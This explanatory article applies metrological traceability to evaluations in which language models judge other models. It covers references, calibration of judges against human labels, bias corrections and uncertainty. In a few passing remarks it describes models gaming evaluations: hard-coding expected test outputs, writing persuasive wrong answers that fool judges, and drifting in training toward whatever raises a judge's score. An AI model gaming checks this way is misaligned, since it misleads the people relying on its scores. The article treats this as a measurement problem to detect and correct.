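# Traceability chains for AI evaluation when models judge other models

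## What traceability means, and what a model-judged score is

A measurement result is metrologically traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each adding to the uncertainty, links it to a stated reference. The concept comes from metrology, the science of measurement, and it lets a buyer in one country rely on a mass that a seller measured in another. AI developers now have a use for it too, because they score many AI systems, and train some, on the verdicts of other language models, known as judges. People read the resulting percentages as measurements, so it is fair to ask what reference they are traceable to.

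### From a shop scale to the kilogram

A grocer puts a bag of flour on a scale, and the display shows 1,003 grams. The bag's mass is the measurand, the quantity the grocer intends to measure. The display gives only a reading, which the grocer can convert into a mass only if somebody has compared the scale with an object of known mass. Suppose an inspector did so last month, using a laboratory weight certified at 1,000.0 grams, with an uncertainty of 0.1 gram. The scale showed 1,002 grams on average, and single readings scattered by about 1 gram. So the scale reads about 2 grams high near one kilogram, and the bag's mass is about 1,001 grams, give or take a little over a gram.

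The inspector's comparison was a calibration. JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, through which eight international organisations agree on the vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as an operation in two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's indications relate to the values of a standard, with the uncertainties on both sides. The second uses that relation to obtain a result from an indication. Calibration leaves the scale as it was; turning a screw until the display shows 1,000 would be an adjustment. (Machine-learning researchers also call a model "calibrated" when its confidence matches its accuracy, which is a different matter.)

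Some doubt remains after the correction, and metrologists call it measurement uncertainty. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters), a set of questions and answers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after the measurement. The minimum way to express this uncertainty is a plus-or-minus figure, while a probability distribution expresses it fully.

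A laboratory arrived at the certificate's 0.1 gram by comparing the weight with a better one, and other laboratories had made similar comparisons all the way up to a national standard. This sequence is called a calibration hierarchy, and JCGM notes in entry 2.40 that uncertainty necessarily increases along it. According to OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, ranking standards by their uncertainty has the practical benefit of matching each one to a particular use.

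Long chains reduce accuracy. Before the measurement units were redefined in 2018, the chain for mass ended at a single metal object, the international prototype of the kilogram, which its keepers used only once every 50 years. Weights far below one kilogram needed several calibrations in a row, and according to Possolo and colleagues, their uncertainty grew in proportion to the number of comparisons. A device called the Kibble balance now realises the unit of mass, and convenient fractions of it, directly in the laboratory.

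### The definition and its notes

The third edition of JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) defines *metrological traceability* (entry 2.41) as a "property of a measurement result" whereby a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects the result to a reference, and each calibration contributes to the measurement uncertainty. Possolo and colleagues insist that only results can be traceable, not instruments, laboratories or certificates. A grocer who owns a calibrated scale but cannot explain how a reading became a mass, and with what uncertainty, has no traceable result. The provider of a result has to support the claim of traceability, and the user has to assess it.

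Several of JCGM's notes to the definition are relevant to AI. Anyone who specifies a reference must include when it was used to set up the calibration hierarchy. Chains may also branch. If a result depends on several input quantities, each should be traceable, with effort proportional to its contribution. For example, a precise length depends on the object's temperature, so the thermometer may need a chain too.

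A traceable result can still contain a mistake or be too uncertain for a given purpose. For example, a scale with an impeccable traceability chain and an uncertainty of 20 grams is adequate for weighing flour but not saffron.

Metrological traceability is different from a paper trail. JCGM prefers the full term "metrological traceability" because people also speak of document or sample traceability, meaning the history of an item. Theodorsson (2022), in *What metrological traceability is and what it is not!*, a one-page guide for laboratory medicine, adds that a link to the producer of a reference material, or to quality-control samples, does not count as metrological traceability. People who evaluate AI can easily make the same mistake. A careful team keeps the model version, the prompts and every log, and can identify the exact code that produced a score. These records are useful, but they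 don't show how often the judge was right.

The International System of Units (SI) has no unit for correct answers, but metrology allows other references. In a 2018 joint declaration, BIPM, OIML, ILAC and ISO, four international bodies for measurement, accreditation and standards, accepted references such as hardness scales where traceability to the SI is not yet feasible. These references include specified methods and consensus standards, provided they are clearly described and fit for their use.

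Possolo and colleagues give an example closer to an AI score, in which a technician counts 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white blood cells. Calling this count traceable to the number 1 is true but uninformative. A standard for what counts as a neutrophil, such as a varied collection of images with descriptions, gives the count its meaning. The result should also include an uncertainty, here about 8 cells. A benchmark score is also a count, of acceptable answers among all answers, and it likewise needs a standard for "acceptable".

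The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) has a new chapter on nominal properties, which sort things into classes without ranking them, and it includes an entry for "examination traceability". Accept-or-reject verdicts would fit in that chapter. At its *28th Meeting* (2026), JCGM sent the draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote, and its working group on uncertainty reported on a workshop about AI, including uncertainty in AI classification.

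### How a judge turns an answer into a verdict

A judge is a language model given a prompt that contains the original task, the answer to be graded and usually a rubric. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, describes a rubric as a grading framework, developed with domain experts, that sets explicit criteria for each scoring level. The judge replies with text, often some reasoning followed by a verdict in a fixed format. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites work in which judges' ratings came closer to human ratings when the judges had to explain them. A program extracts the verdict from each reply and averages the verdicts to get the score.

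*MedConsultBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that hold medical consultations, uses typical rubric questions. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the system adequately addressed a specific patient concern. For diagnostic reasoning, it awards 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four items. Two board-certified clinicians applied the same rubric to the same cases, so the developers could compare the judge's ratings with the clinicians'.

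The step from text to verdict can fail. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity. One of its judges, GPT-5.5, returned a usable verdict on 99.5% of 21,600 responses, and another, Claude Opus 4.7, on 95.5%, so nearly a thousand responses had a verdict from only one of the two. The instrument therefore includes the prompt, the rubric, the sampling settings and the program that extracts the verdict, as well as the model version. Changing any of these makes a different instrument.

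Evaluators use judges in two main forms. In the pointwise form, the judge receives one answer and accepts, rejects or grades it. In the pairwise form, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe drawbacks of both forms. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while pointwise grades may miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

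The order of the answers can also affect pairwise judging. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. They also tested adding a reference solution to the prompt. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without the solution and in 3 of 20 with it. These models are long out of date, but the experiment illustrates how much an instrument can depend on its prompt.

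Model judges are attractive because they save time and money. RAND, the US research organisation, found that a model with a single rubric in several cases matched or exceeded the accuracy of non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the time and money. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on language generation and found that under 1% of those from before 2023 used model judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period surveyed.

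Judges measure models and also supply reward for training them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) lists comparing models, tuning systems, selecting checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) and reporting progress among their current uses. When a judge supplies the reward, training makes the outputs it accepts more likely. In self-rewarded training, the model judges its own outputs. Unlike an object on a scale, a model in training changes in whatever direction raises its score. Choosing the checkpoint with the best judge score has a little of this effect too.

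### Four quantities

Suppose a judge and a reference both evaluate the same 200 answers from one system. The reference could be a panel of experts following a written procedure. Answers with both verdicts form a calibration set. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Reference accepts | Reference rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 108 | 20 | 128 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 60 | 72 |
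| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The true score θ is the share of outputs that the reference accepts, 120 of 200 or 0.60. The pass rate p is the share that the judge accepts, 128 of 200 or 0.64. The sensitivity t is the probability that the judge accepts an output that the reference accepts, 108 of 120 or 0.90. The false-positive rate f is the probability that the judge accepts an output that the reference rejects, 20 of 80 or 0.25. One equation connects them:

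p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and that the judge passes, and the second is the share that are wrong and that it passes. With the numbers above, 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.64. Correction formulas solve the equation for θ, given p.

Suppose the developer releases a new version that is right just as often but writes more persuasive wrong answers, so that f rises to 0.40. The pass rate becomes 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. The developer can report a gain of six points even though the true score has not changed.

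Evaluators often report a single agreement figure in place of t and f. In the table, judge and reference agree on 168 of 200 answers, or 84%, but this number depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the judge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a pipeline with a model judge to decide whether citations were real, and required 90% agreement with hand-checked labels before using it at scale. The pipeline reached 96%, but a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%, because 88% of the citations in the check set were real.

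The published figures are consistent with a set of 50 citations in which the pipeline got all 44 real ones right and missed two of the six fabricated ones. If it called those two "real", then t was 1 and f was one in three, but six cases are too few to estimate f reliably. On a more balanced sample, the pipeline beat the trivial strategy, with an accuracy of 72% against 55%.

### When a model is the end of the chain

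Yang and colleagues found that 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly validated a judge against human evaluation, roughly one for every three that used a judge. They used language models to extract this information, and human readers of 90 papers agreed with the model on 88.9% of them. Validation tends to rest on raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) criticise this measure in *Reliability without Validity* because it makes no allowance for chance and overstates how well a judge can tell good answers from bad.

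The problem is harder when the check is itself another model. Suppose an evaluator validates a cheap judge against a stronger one that nobody has compared with people, a program or an answer key. Even if the evaluator has documented every step, the chain ends at a model's unverified judgment. High agreement between the two judges is weak evidence that either is accurate, because they may share errors, just as two scales from the same factory may both read 2 grams high.

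*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, compared two judges with 320 human labels. The judges agreed with the labels at almost the same rate, 82.2% and 81.9%. But on the question of what became of the disputed claim, one judge had a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of 0.52 and the other 0.40. The paper rightly treats the second judge as a robustness test, and expressly not as a replacement for human validation.

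Models can also be part of the reference in less obvious ways. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validated its judges against six raters, four people and two frontier language models. It reports agreement separately for each group, so a reader can still trace the judges to human ratings, which the pooled figure alone would not allow. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web content into AI answers, accepts a judge as "a measured instrument, not as an unexamined source of truth". According to the survey, the risk of circularity is greatest when one model rewrites a text, generates the response and scores it.

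Official guidance calls for the missing link but does not yet specify how to build it. NAAIMES tells evaluators to validate judge outputs against human judgements on a representative sample, but leaves open how large the sample should be and what to do when the human raters disagree. In the United States, the task falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced CAISI's first draft of evaluation practices and noted that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

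CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured. Their open questions include when AI systems should evaluate other AI systems at all, and how best to use and validate a model judge.

The parts of the grocer's chain have these counterparts in a model-judged evaluation:

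| Part of the chain | Weighing flour | Model-judged evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Mass of the bag | Share of answers that experts would accept as correct |
| Reference | The kilogram, as a national standard realises it | An answer key, a program or proof check, or labels from people following a stated procedure |
| Intermediate standard | Laboratory weight with a certificate | A stronger judge, if someone has compared it with the reference |
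| Instrument | Shop scale | Judge: model version, prompt, rubric, settings and extraction program |
| Reading | 1,003 grams | Pass rate p |
| Calibration | Laboratory weight on the scale | Calibration set, which yields t and f |
| Result | 1,001 grams, give or take a little over a gram | Estimate of θ with its uncertainty |
| Check between calibrations | Test weight that stays in the shop | Anchor set: outputs with frozen reference labels that the judge rescores from time to time |

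## What can serve as the reference

The kilogram is the reference for a grocer's scale. For a judge model, the reference can be a computer-checked proof, a set of software tests, an answer key, expert labels, crowd preferences or a later outcome such as user satisfaction. Choosing the reference also defines what the true score θ means. A reference may give inconsistent verdicts, or it may consistently apply a criterion other than the one the evaluator cares about. Repeating the check can reveal inconsistency but not a wrong criterion.

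### Proofs, tests and answer keys

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, and it gives the same result every time. But the result applies to the formal statement, which somebody has translated from a question in ordinary mathematical language. If the translator mistypes a condition so that no object satisfies it, any claim about "every object that satisfies the condition" becomes provable, and the checker will correctly accept an empty proof. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that formal verification still depends on people understanding the tools and confirming that the inputs are well specified. Nearly all the uncertainty of a proof-checked score therefore comes from the translation. Evaluators can estimate it by asking mathematicians to compare a sample of formal statements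 with the original questions.

Unit tests run software on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They establish how the software behaves on those inputs, but they don't cover other inputs or anything nobody wrote a test for, such as readability. A failed test is good evidence of a fault, unless the test requires something that the task did not. A pass means only that these tests found no fault, and a model can pass by hard-coding the expected outputs. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give software benchmarks that models can game as an example of instruments that fail to measure engineering ability.

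An answer key suits questions with one short answer, but someone still has to decide when two answers are the same. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question in the benchmark PHYBench about the tension in a rope around three balls. The key gives √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, and the benchmark's grading program gave it zero.

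Many of the 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) have a formula as the answer, which can be written in different notations. To avoid comparing formulas, the team supplied values for the physical quantities, including some irrelevant ones, and asked for a number. They considered having a language model translate between notations but decided that this would add a source of error. A numerical key doesn't check the reasoning, however, and it doesn't remove every ambiguity. After the final runs, the team discovered that two prompts had left a convention open, and the key had to allow for the conventions the models had used.

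### When the key is wrong

Ansari and colleagues had physicists review apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks and decide whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, the model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. The other three, which experts had written specially, also had problems. The reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed-matter theory, and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

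On CritPt, the reviewers had no access to the official solutions and derived their own. The model had scored 32.3% on 70 challenges. It scored 82.6% on the 56 that the reviewers covered, before they changed the wording of any question. The reviewers covered only challenges they had the expertise to review, which may explain some of the 50-point gap but probably not all of it.

However, these corrections mostly raise the model's score. On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, so they could not find questions where a wrong answer matched a wrong key. Dropping failed questions also raises a score automatically. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the team kept 116 of 202 questions, and the score went from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had scored zero on the 86 dropped questions, its original correct answers would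 give it 82% on the remaining 116. Most of the dropped questions presumably deserved to go, but estimating a key's error rate requires a random sample, including questions that the model apparently got right.

Chandra and colleagues initially thought that the best system, GPT-6 Astra, had missed several more problems than it had. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was correct. Astra's final score was 49 of 50. One remaining error in the answer key would be worth two percentage points, as much as Astra's distance from a perfect score.

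In metrology, JCGM counts a comparison of two standards as a calibration if the purpose is to check one of them and, if necessary, correct its value and uncertainty. An expert could do something close to this for an answer key by deriving the answer afresh, without seeing the key or the model's answer. Rereading a solution because a strong model disagrees with it is a weaker check, since the reader has already seen a suggested correction and nobody rereads the solutions the model agrees with.

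Grading rubrics need the same scrutiny. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, applied its rubrics to the reference papers and reports that the task authors had supplied. Many got full marks, but two failed a mandatory criterion, and one published paper scored 50% on a task where the accompanying report scored 92%. A low score alone doesn't show whether the paper leaves out part of the task or the rubric requires things that good work can do without.

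### Human labels as measurements

For most open-ended tasks, the reference is a group of people. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a reading that contains the true value plus three kinds of error:

label = true value + item error + rater error + situational error

Item error comes from the item being labelled, as when an ambiguous claim leads everyone to make the same mistake. Rater error is stable within a person. For example, someone without medical knowledge may misjudge a claim about vitamin D every time. Situational error varies from one occasion to the next, for example when a rater is tired.

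A larger panel removes only some of this. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But adding raters doesn't help with an item that misleads all of them. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) warns that supposed gold standards are often biased and almost always noisy. A well-known statistical model estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity, as one would for a judge. Han and colleagues add terms for how difficult each item is and how easy it is to guess.

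Graded ratings have the further problem that some people are harsher than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, correct for this with a many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers use for marking essays. It describes the odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

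If one rater is one unit more severe than another, the odds of the higher score are about 0.37 times as large, whatever the answer. If raters overlap enough, the model can separate a rater's severity from an answer's quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per answer as an example, but stress that the groups of raters must have answers in common. If only one group scores certain answers, nobody can tell whether those answers were poor or the group was strict.

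They applied the model to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters on seven-point scales. Where two people had rated the same summary, agreement was modest. Quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy, and 22.6% of the paired ratings for factual accuracy were more than one point apart. The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, a model called T5 led the other models. After correction, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries, partly because a severe rater who favoured the middle of the scale had scored one of those two models.

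Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the new ranking should be treated with caution. They fitted the model separately for each system because a joint version could not be estimated, so the comparison assumes that the separate scales are aligned. Rater models also often assume that a rater is equally severe towards all subjects and that the order of rating makes no difference, assumptions that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises.

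Human scores also vary less between annotators for some metrics than for others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three trained annotators score 242 conversations in which voice agents handled retail and telecom requests. For each metric, they divided the range of the annotators' average scores by the mean, then averaged the result over six test configurations.

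| Human baseline | Metrics, with the relative range among three annotators |
|---|---|
| Stable | Critical field accuracy (0.11), turn efficiency (0.14), confirmation recall (0.15), user experience score (0.15) |
| In between | Irreversible action safety (0.15), safety recall (0.20), error rate (0.20) |
| Unstable | Confirmation precision (0.27), number of turns needed to recover from an error (0.46), goal achievement after a speech-recognition error (0.77) |

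In one telecom configuration, the three annotators put the average number of recovery turns at 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. The rubric has to make clear what counts as a recovery turn before anyone can say whether a judge counts them accurately. On the two safety metrics, however, the annotators were fairly consistent, and in telecom all three gave far higher scores than the model judges did, so their scores provide at least a usable baseline for the judges.

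The table probably makes the annotators look more reliable than they are. Averages over about 40 conversations can agree even when the scores for individual conversations differ. One annotator's retail scores were identical in all three configurations, so they provide no independent check. Some of the human averages for the two recall metrics also exceed 1, which is impossible for an ordinary proportion.

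Even accurate labels can be insufficient if they confirm only errors. Physion-Eval contains 9,569 AI-generated video clips, with human reports of physical glitches in 8,745 of them. Nobody has verified that the remaining clips are free of glitches, so *VeriPhy* (2026), which uses the collection to test an automated evaluator, cannot give a false-alarm rate. Similarly, a calibration set for a judge of answers can't yield both t and f if it has confirmed errors but no confirmed good answers.

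Persuasive wrong answers can fool raters as well as judges. Suppose 60% of a system's answers are correct, and a panel accepts 95% of these. If an equally accurate new version writes more convincing wrong answers, so that the panel accepts 25% of them instead of 10%, the share of all answers the panel accepts rises from 61% to 67%. Here θ itself has risen, but correctness, which the developer wanted to measure, has not. A judge that reproduced the panel's labels perfectly would show the same gain, and no calibration against this panel could reveal the problem. Revealing it would take a better procedure, such as having raters run the code or look up the sources.

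### Crowd preferences and later outcomes

Crowd preferences are cheaper than expert labels but more easily swayed by persuasive answers. People see two answers and vote for one, and a statistical model (often Bradley–Terry) turns the votes into win rates. The votes show which answer this crowd preferred, but not whether either answer was correct, and a win rate is meaningful only relative to the systems being compared. Its uncertainty comes from who votes and what they ask, as well as from the number of votes.

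Later outcomes, such as a satisfied customer or a repair that holds, are closer to what developers and users ultimately want. But they take time to observe, many things besides the answer affect them, and people who respond to a survey may differ from those who don't. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists user satisfaction surveys among the indirect indicators from which evaluators have to infer what they want to know. The "user experience score" in the voice-agent study is even less direct, since annotators assigned it from conversation logs. Its stability shows that annotators agree about the logs, but it is weak evidence that customers were happy.

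### Questions with more than one right answer

Sometimes raters disagree because several answers are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking whether a comment is toxic. A forced-choice question requires "yes" or "no", while a response-set question lets the rater tick every reasonable option, including both.

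Suppose all raters consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable for a comment, but 80% pick "no" when forced to choose. The majority label is "no", so a judge that answers "yes" looks wrong, although every rater would have accepted its verdict. Guerdan and colleagues' model separates three things that a forced choice mixes together: how raters interpret the item, lapses in their attention, and how they choose between equally reasonable options. In the first version of the paper, they tested five commercial models on toxicity ratings. The judge chosen by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen using response sets, which include every answer a rater finds reasonable. A simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

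In other cases, individual raters are sure of their answers but groups of them disagree. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts annotators of racist texts into clusters with similar perspectives and gives each cluster its own severity scale instead of using one consensus label. Chew and colleagues offer a test of whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several individual ones. If it has several, panels from different populations are different references, and pooling them would hide the difference. The evaluator has to state whose judgment the score refers to.

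### Annotators who use language models

A reference made of human labels may contain the output of language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Such use is probably more common than this suggests, because detection is unreliable and more experienced researchers reported it more often. The paper cites one estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on models to produce text, and another study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the researchers surveyed used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. These findings concern written answers, and the share could be much lower for ratings, because workers have less reason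 to consult a model when they only have to click.

Many evaluators deliberately show annotators a model's suggested label to approve or change. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. Evaluating models against these assisted labels instead of purely human ones raised F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels, even though the models had not improved. A developer who calibrates a judge on labels that the same model suggested is partly comparing the judge with itself.

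Excluding models altogether has a drawback too, because they can catch things that people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what texts reveal of their speakers, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own first judgment. In several cases, the output included something they had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence suggesting that the speaker was vegetarian. This order lets evaluators keep the first judgments as an independent human reference and record every later change.

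### When people cannot judge the answer

Some answers are now too long or too difficult for the available experts to assess. Marro and colleagues propose a protocol in which people check alleged errors instead of whole answers. They tried it on mathematics with eight models.

One model writes a question and its own solution. Other models may criticize the question or the solution, and one successful criticism removes the question. Another model then answers the question, and the model that wrote it must either accept the answer or submit a critique with a "witness", which is evidence checkable from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample to a claimed lemma or an algebraic slip in a particular line. A panel of models votes on the critique, and people decide when the vote is not unanimous. An answer counts as correct if no critique against it succeeds. It can also fail for obscurity if it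 skips or doesn't explain crucial steps, which gives some protection against answers that only sound right.

A valid witness proves that an answer is wrong, but the lack of one shows only that these critics found none within their budget. Critics trained in similar ways may all miss the same mistake. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this and define correctness relative to the critics, the verifier and the budget. Rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators, which suggests that witnesses are easy to check, but this doesn't show how many errors all the critics missed. When the panel of models is unanimous, no human looks at the case, so the chain ends with a model.

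The protocol estimates each model's strength relative to the other models and to the questions the models wrote, so it can support a claim that one model is better than another. It does not estimate what share of a model's answers experts would accept. It is also of little use for subjective tasks, where there may be no witness.

### Objections to the metrology analogy

A metrologist could object that the quality of an answer has no unit. Ratings from 1 to 7 are ordinal, so the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 6 to 7, and even an average is questionable. JCGM's definition of traceability allows the reference to be a measurement procedure "including the measurement unit for a non-ordinal quantity". Read strictly, this excludes ordinal quantities. It could also mean that the procedure must include a unit only if the quantity has one. This looser reading fits better with the fact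 that BIPM and its partner organisations accept hardness scales, which are also ordinal.

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by counting acceptable answers, since 60% acceptable is twice 30%, though the threshold for "acceptable" is still a convention.

Another option is to turn the ratings into a proper scale with a Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, connects this model to the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which sets out conditions under which ordered data support a scale with equal steps. These conditions can be tested for AI systems because their response probabilities are observable, although sampling error and tests that mix several abilities make this harder. Real ratings can fail such checks, as Sachdeva and Boudol found when they had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. For questions about violence, dehumanisation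 and genocide, the thresholds between response options came out in the wrong order, so a higher option did not consistently require a more hateful comment. The models nevertheless agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's α was 0.758 for violence), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

The more serious objection is that people dispute what they are measuring. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* calls the definition of constructs for AI unresolved. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because each rests on normative as well as technical decisions. It also found that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom benchmark datasets were made. Perrier agrees that attributes such as capability and alignment are ill-defined, and adds that AI systems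 change over time and behave differently in different contexts.

Perrier still argues for a measurement theory of AI because without one, researchers can't compare results across groups, and risk analysts can't use methods that require well-defined scales. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* similarly warns against mistaking a rise on a leaderboard for scientific progress. These are good reasons to want a theory, but they don't show that "helpfulness" is a single quantity.

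A more modest approach comes from laboratory medicine. The activity of an enzyme in a blood sample depends on the temperature and the reagents, so laboratories can compare results only if they use the same procedure. Theodorsson's list of admissible references starts with the definition of an SI unit but also includes values assigned to an international conventional calibrator or by an international harmonisation protocol. Laboratories can agree on such values without first settling every question about the substance they are measuring.

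An AI evaluator can report the share of answers that a specified panel accepts under a published protocol. Other teams could repeat the procedure and check the result, even if they disagreed about what makes an answer helpful. The result would not measure helpfulness in general, and scores from two protocols would not be comparable until someone had applied both to the same answers.

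## Calibrating one judge against the reference

An evaluator with a reference can estimate the judge's sensitivity t and false-positive rate f from a calibration set, then use both rates to convert the judge's pass rate p into an estimate of the true score θ.

### From pass rate to true score

The pass rate combines the right answers and the wrong answers that the judge passes:

p = θt + (1 − θ)f

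This is the same as p = f + θ(t − f). A system with no acceptable outputs would still have a pass rate of f, a perfect system would have a pass rate of t, and all other systems lie on the straight line between them. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

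Suppose a judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, and it passes 62% of a system's outputs. Then θ = (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. The raw pass rate is only two points too high, partly because θ happens to be close to f / (f + 1 − t), which is two-thirds for this judge, where its two kinds of error cancel. The judge overstates scores below that point and understates scores above it. A system with a true score of 0.20 would get a pass rate of 0.34, and one with a true score of 0.90 would get 0.83.

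A pass rate below f gives a negative estimate of θ. Sampling error may explain a rate slightly below f, but a rate far below it means the calibration doesn't fit these outputs, and truncating the estimate to zero would hide the mismatch.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The evaluator has to estimate all three numbers in the formula. The pass rate comes from n judged outputs, f from the m₀ calibration items that the reference rejected, and t from the m₁ items that it accepted. Lee and colleagues combine the three uncertainties with a standard approximation, the delta method:

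Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

The first term is the ordinary sampling variance of a percentage, which shrinks as the judge scores more outputs. The second is the variance of the estimated f, multiplied by (1 − θ)² because f affects only the wrong answers. A poor estimate of f hardly matters if nearly all of a system's answers are right. The third term is the counterpart for t, which affects only the right answers.

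The denominator is the square of t − f, known as Youden's J, which measures how well the judge separates good outputs from bad. A judge with J = 1 makes no mistakes, and one with J = 0 passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about θ. Because J is squared in the denominator, halving it doubles the width of the interval if nothing else changes.

Suppose the evaluator in the example had 2,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration items of each kind.

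| Source of uncertainty | Term | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 2,000 judged outputs | 0.62 × 0.38 / 2,000 | 0.000118 | 29% |
| False-positive rate, from 200 rejected items | 0.40² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 200 | 0.000128 | 31% |
| Sensitivity, from 200 accepted items | 0.60² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 200 | 0.000162 | 40% |

The terms add up to 0.000408. Dividing by 0.70² gives a variance of 0.00083, so the standard error is 0.029. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives 0.60 ± 0.057.

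An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would have reported 0.62 ± 0.021. That interval is just over a third as wide as the corrected one, but it estimates the judge's rate of yes verdicts, not the true score. With a million judged outputs, the uncorrected interval would shrink to ±0.001 around 0.62 and exclude the true score. The corrected interval would shrink only to ±0.048, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 calibration items.

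For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each group of calibration items, and about two of each to the judged outputs. This prevents a judge that made no mistakes on 15 items from counting as infallible. They tested the interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true scores, with t = 0.90, f = 0.30, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration items. The corrected interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few true scores near the point where the judge's errors cancel.

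None of these intervals include errors in the reference itself, because Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth.

### What constant errors do to a gain

Suppose a developer improves a system from a true score of θ₁ to θ₂, and the judge's error rates stay the same. Subtracting one pass rate from the other eliminates the separate f, and what remains is

p₂ − p₁ = (t − f)(θ₂ − θ₁)

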